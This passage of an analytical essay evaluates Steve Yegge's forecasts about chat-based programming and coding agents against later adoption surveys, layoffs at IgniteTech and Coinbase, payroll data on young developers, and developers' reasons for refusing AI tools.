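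Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent. Yegge classed Cursor as a chat tool despite its built-in agent, and in Las Vegas he recommended only agents that run in a terminal. A developer who let Cursor's agent edit her files could reasonably say in a survey that she used an agent. On a broad definition, agents were common by late 2026. In *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, Cross (2026) reported that 90 per cent of developers in a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, used coding agents weekly. The same survey put the share of new code written entirely by AI at 47 per cent.

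Spending varied even more. *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* (Van Eyck, 2026) summarised industry reports in which agents opened more pull requests than people did at the most advanced companies, while the median company paid twelve dollars for an AI seat. Yegge had told companies to find an extra $50,000 per developer by the end of 2025. Even if twelve dollars covered only one day, a seat would cost about $3,000 per working year.

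After arguing with Claude about his estimated dates, Yegge wrote that readers might need to add six months to all of them.

| Forecast | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat lasts at least three years, perhaps ten (December 2024) | Yegge preferred agents by March 2025, but thought 60 per cent of developers still used chat tools in April 2026 | Wrong about the best method; still open for how long people use it |
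| Chat is a last resort "for many" by the third quarter of 2025 | About 31 per cent used agents even monthly, according to Tech Brew | Wrong, except for a small group |
| Agent clusters arrive by the third quarter of 2025 | Yegge ran a dozen agents, but was still building the software to manage them | True for a few experts |
| Agent fleets arrive by early 2026 | Gas Town came out on 1 January and failed within months | Prototype on time, ordinary use late |
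| Developers do little direct coding by the end of 2025 | AI wrote 47 per cent of new code in the 2026 survey reported by Cross | Wrong for the typical developer |
| The 2025 forecasts come true with six months added | Imprint had parallel workspaces in April 2026 and a fleet in July | About right for one very keen company |

Yegge was right about the direction in every row about agents. His dates are for when he or a few others could first do something, and most developers took much longer. He underestimated agents in December, then in March expected developers to adopt them sooner than they did.

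Some developers doubted that fleets of agents were worth having. *We never needed software factories* (2026) argues that factories exist to produce identical copies, which software developers can make for almost nothing. Its author thought very few people came close to getting the most out of ordinary coding agents.

### How far agents work without people

Yegge's other December prediction, that a human would manage everything above the leaf tasks, was more accurate but still overstated how much a human would have to manage. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the job in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read, let alone divide into leaf tasks by hand.

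Translating a program suits agents unusually well, though, because the old program defines what the new one should do and developers can compare the two automatically. With a new product, somebody first has to decide what it should do.

Google DeepMind's figures are more typical of everyday development. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is roughly the division of labour Yegge expected, with AI writing most of the code and people directing it, though he did not expect the remaining 12 per cent of changes to be made without that help.

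People also still had work to do around the code. Software Engineering Daily's *The Rise of the Software Factories* (2026) describes individual developers becoming much faster while most companies gained far less, because sorting requests, reviewing changes and approving releases still took time. This is the limit we would expect from the task graph when only the leaves speed up. Uber also had to work out how to organise the rest of the work around agents. Software Engineering Daily's *Uber's Approach to Running a Software Factory* (2026) attributes friction at nearly every stage to code arriving faster than older processes could handle.

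Yegge's experience with his own game, Wyvern, supports the same conclusion. In August 2026, he wrote that Anthropic's Fable model had cleared more than half of what he called a 100-year backlog of work on the game. But when somebody from Anthropic asked what he would do once Fable could write everything, he thought it the silliest question he had heard in years. He said that a decent online game would take tens of thousands of sessions with the model, and that he would have to supply focus and taste throughout. Players immediately rejected the artwork and stories that models produced.

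He still predicted that human code review, a large part of the job, would be "completely done and gone" by 2027, apart from what compliance rules required.

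## How readers responded and what happened to developers who refused

Yegge began the December essay by recalling that "The Death of the Junior Developer" had made people mad. The new essay attracted much less attention. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, lists the Sourcegraph post with 21 points on Hacker News, where programmers vote on links, on 11 December 2024. The junior developer essay got 56 points in June, and "Cheating Is All You Need", by then almost two years old, got 73 in January 2025. The count for the December essay may leave out votes for a second copy on Yegge's Medium page. The Medium copy drew 15 comments on the link-sharing site daily.dev.

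John Allsopp posted a link to the Sourcegraph essay on the conference-video site Conffab on 23 December, introducing it in a few lines as an update to the junior essay. He quoted Yegge's summary of his old argument about models taking over leaf tasks, so Allsopp's readers did not see the new argument about stubbornness.

The most prominent response was O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It*, published in February 2025, in which he cites the essay by name and agrees that the programmers in danger are those who cling to old methods. O'Reilly was more optimistic than Yegge about the total number of jobs. He reasoned that if AI makes programmers ten times as productive but creates twenty times as many uses for programming, the world will need twice as many programmers.

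O'Reilly also drew on the economic historian James Bessen, who studied the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. Bessen found that new mill workers took about as long to reach full pay as apprentices in the old craft had, and that the largest productivity gains took decades. This supports Yegge's view that people learn a new way of working by doing it, but gives less support to his insistence that they start immediately.

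Later admirers of Yegge tend to skip "The Death of the Stubborn Developer", in which he predicted years of chat-based programming. Perception Theory's *The Prophet of Vibe Coding* says nobody has predicted AI's effect on software development more accurately, but it goes straight from "The Death of the Junior Developer" to "Revenge of the Junior Developer". That omission makes his record look better than it was.

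### Employers who dismissed people over AI

In the essay, Yegge told developers to learn chat "or else" but didn't specify the consequence. By February 2025, he thought he knew what it was. In his talk "Why Coding By Hand Is Dead", he showed a line from his planned book warning that anyone not using chat full-time was about to be left behind, and asked whether he could back it up. The week before, a couple of people on an expert panel had told him about companies whose engineers refused to let a model write their code. He summed up the companies' response as "we're just gonna fire 30% of our workforce" and hire people who wanted to use AI.

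Yegge, who thought many companies were overreacting to AI, said he was astonished. He had heard the story second-hand and didn't name the company. Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't support the essay's claim that holdouts fall behind because colleagues who use chat get more done, since an employer who fires holdouts straight away never finds out whether that is true.

The largest documented case predates the essay. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, replaced nearly 80% of his workforce between early 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Vaughan had required everyone to work only on AI projects on Mondays, which cost a fifth of the payroll. Some people flatly refused. Technical staff resisted most and kept pointing out what AI couldn't do.

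They may well have been right. Yegge himself says models could not do most leaf tasks until about May 2024, after Vaughan had replaced the staff. Vaughan points to high profits and to products built in as little as four days, but nobody knows how IgniteTech would have done with its old workforce. In 2025 he said he would do it again but did not recommend it to others. At a conference in June 2026, he said that next time he would start by replacing people (Stoller 2026, *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*).

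Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest case involving programmers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*, reports that the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, bought licences for two coding assistants and told every engineer to set them up by the end of the week. He called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting and fired the ones who had no good reason for it. He had told engineers they didn't have to use the tools every day yet, so those he fired lost their jobs over a far smaller demand than Yegge's.

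In May 2026 Coinbase announced much larger cuts, but for other reasons. *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Armstrong blamed a downturn in cryptocurrency and wanted fewer layers of management, with small teams directing AI agents. The article also says that OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

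| Employer | When | Jobs lost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed companies in Yegge's talk | By February 2025 | 30 per cent of the workforce, number unknown | Engineers refused to use AI |
| IgniteTech | 2023 to early 2024 | "Hundreds", nearly 80 per cent of staff | Staff resisted AI |
| Coinbase | Reported August 2025 | Number not given | Engineers missed the deadline to set up AI tools |
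| Coinbase | May 2026 | Just under 700, or 14 per cent | Crypto downturn, flatter management, work with AI |

Google, Microsoft and Shopify had also required or strongly encouraged the use of AI by August 2025, but the Fortune reports mention no dismissals there for refusing. Developers could lose their jobs for refusing AI, but the named cases come from two unusually determined chief executives, and IgniteTech's figure covers all employees, not just developers. The cases show what those executives believed about AI, but they include no comparison between the work of people who refused it and the work of colleagues who used it.

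### Young developers lost the most ground

The best American employment data show that younger developers have suffered more than older ones. The reverse should have happened if refusal were the main danger and juniors were adopting AI faster than seniors, as Yegge came to believe.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They published a first version in August 2025 and extended it a year later. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then follow employment in each group by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

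By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Software developers belong to the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study monthly, shows that employment has fallen sharply for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest group and grown for everyone older. According to Yesha Sivan's newsletter, which cites the 2025 version of the study, employment for the youngest developers fell 20 per cent between October 2022 and July 2025.

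Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Departures fell, and among the young they fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. This pattern fits the essay even less well, because someone who never gets a first job has had no chance to refuse to use AI in it. Employers might prefer applicants who use AI, but payroll records can't show that.

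These figures don't prove that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of the youngest workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimate drops to 9 points after accounting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, and to 8 after adding interest rates and remote work. The margin of error on the 8-point estimate includes zero. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI has its effect, if models are best at knowledge people learn from textbooks. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

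*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, adds that young people lost ground in occupations that depend on written knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge learned through practice. This is close to the distinction Yegge drew in his first essay between leaf and interior tasks.

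Yegge's earlier essay on junior developers was therefore partly right about who was in trouble. In the sequel he dropped seniority as the wrong way to describe them, but it predicts who lost ground far better than he allowed. The payroll data can't settle whether seniority or stubbornness mattered more, because they don't record who used AI. Stubborn seniors may have done badly while other seniors did well, and an average for the whole age group would hide it.

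"Revenge" was even further from these results. Yegge expected that companies that had to make cuts to pay for AI would keep junior developers, who were cheaper and were adopting AI faster. He thought hiring was flat because companies didn't yet know what to do. Fifteen months later, the gap for young workers had widened.

His evidence that juniors were keener on AI came mostly from conversations with industry leaders, and a survey that Lichtenberg cites gives some reason to doubt it. Writer, a company that sells AI agents, found that one in three workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans, rising to 41 per cent among millennials and Generation Z. The survey covered many kinds of jobs and counted deliberately poor work as well as refusal, so it is weak evidence about young programmers in particular.

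### A standard that kept moving

By March 2025, Yegge considered developers who programmed mainly through chat, as his December essay had demanded, only "middle-of-the-pack". He still told people who wrote code by hand to switch to chat, but he now wanted everyone to practice with coding agents until they could use one well. He said that developers who refused AI altogether "have lost".

In 2026, the Gas Town launch post set out eight stages in a programmer's adoption of AI. As Perception Theory describes them, a developer starts with no AI and moves on to autocomplete, then to an agent inside the code editor, an agent in a terminal, several agents at once and finally a program that manages agents. Chat is not a separate stage in this description. A developer who had done only what the December essay advised would be near the bottom.

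This can reasonably be defended, since the tools changed quickly and advice about them should change too. Yegge also thought some of what people had learned from chat remained useful, because developers still had to break a project into tasks small enough for an agent. He warned against putting work off until the tools improved, which he compared to waiting for traffic to die down: "Your drive will be shorter, sure. But you will arrive last."

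But a prediction whose standard moves this way is very hard to prove wrong. Suppose a developer took up chat in December 2024 and lost her job in 2026. That should count against the essay, because she did what it asked, but under the later standard she lost her job because she hadn't learned to run several agents. A colleague who refused everything and is still employed doesn't count against it either, because the essay says only that holdouts' doom will come "soon enough". If both outcomes fit, the claim is nearly true by definition.

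"Revenge" is easier to refute because it gives a date. Yegge expected traditional programming, which he counted as including reliance on completions, to become obsolete around 2027. A fair test of the December essay would also need a standard set in advance. Researchers could take developers of similar experience at the same companies, record who mainly used chat in December 2024, and compare their jobs and pay two years later. The employment figures by age and the stories of dismissals can't provide that comparison.

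Some readers thought the stages measured the wrong thing. Responding to Yegge's "Revenge", the web developer Chris Coyier wrote that people who deeply understand a system, and can fix and prevent its problems, would remain as valuable as ever. After a 2026 interview with Yegge, a reader of The Pragmatic Engineer commented, "Everyone having a nailgun does not make everyone a home builder."

### The case for refusing

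In "Revenge", Yegge attributed refusal to fear. He thought senior developers were heavily invested in the way things were and mistook that investment for job security. Developers who held back gave other reasons, several of them better than he suggests.

One is the fear of losing skills. In a December 2025 discussion of the blog post *Engineers who dismiss AI* (2025), which says that refusers are falling behind, a programmer called plastic-enjoyer described feeling "a little dumber" after every use of AI. The programmer used it sparingly and worried about a generation who could not program without it. A feeling is weak evidence, but the worry is sensible because somebody has to be able to tell when a model's code is wrong. The best reply is that developers can protect their skills without giving up AI, by writing some code by hand and having the model explain whatever they don't follow. But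 this takes time, and an employer who wants twice the output may not allow it.

Others object to code that nobody understands. The programmer Avdi Grimm quotes an essay called "The Death and Rebirth of Programming", which argues that once a model can rewrite code faster than anyone can understand it, developers should preserve what the system does and what it is for, not the code itself. A commenter who had learned from Grimm's books was dismayed and pointed out that models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic. Thorough tests are the strongest answer to this, since they can check each new version no matter who or what wrote it. But they check only what somebody thought to test, and a developer who doesn't understand the system will find it harder to know what to test.

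Yegge had a good answer in February 2025, when he said chat-oriented programming differed from careless vibe coding because the developer made the model explain its output, understood the result and took ownership of it. His example was a GitLab engineer who had banned her team from vibe coding while she was on call, because she would have to debug code that its author didn't understand. By 2026 he was telling people to stop looking at their code, so that answer is now much harder for him to give.

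The GitLab engineer's rule is also about responsibility. Prahlad Yeri (2025) put the complaint in the title of a blog post, *I am a programmer, not a rubber-stamp that approves Copilot generated code*. A developer whose employer will blame her when code breaks has good reason to want to understand it first. One reader replied that programmers have long copied answers from Stack Overflow without understanding them and imported libraries they have never read. That is true, and it shows that few developers ever met the standard Yeri defends. But a popular library usually has many users who have already found its worst faults, whereas a model's new code may have had no users.

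The last reason is that people enjoy writing code. In *Programming Isn't Special*, Glyph recalls calling himself a "code poet" in his teens, until other people's mockery made him stop. He still believes code can be beautiful, and says the invention he is best known for began as an aesthetic reaction. Yegge replied that coding is fun in the way Sudoku is fun, but that programmers are really there to launch things. That fairly describes what employers pay for, but it gives people who liked the old job no reason to like the new one.

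Yegge made the same case against AI more vividly than most refusers did. After programming with Kim and another colleague, he said it was as though Disneyland had made the rides almost instantaneous, so that "all that's left is standing in line." The model had done the interesting parts and left the three of them with fiddly integration work. He expected this to improve as people became more ambitious about what they built.

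A developer in Conffab's *A Month of Chat-Oriented Programming* reached a similar verdict after about six weeks with Claude Code. He had expected it to fail but changed his mind after producing far more than he could have alone, probably at higher quality, and with about 1,500 tests. He still would have preferred not to do it again for at least a year.

None of these reasons removes the career risk of refusing AI. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, called much of the hostility to AI among developers justified, but warned that anyone who believed AI was useless or would soon fade was taking a very real risk. He quoted the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who argued that programming had changed permanently even if the AI companies never made their money back. Willison's warning is narrower than Yegge's and easier to defend, because developers can accept that the tools work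 and still decide how much to use them.

Heavy users of agents had problems too. In "The AI Vampire", published in February 2026, Yegge described how working with agents was exhausting them. Perception Theory credits him with naming a compulsion many developers felt at the time to keep finding more for their agents to do.
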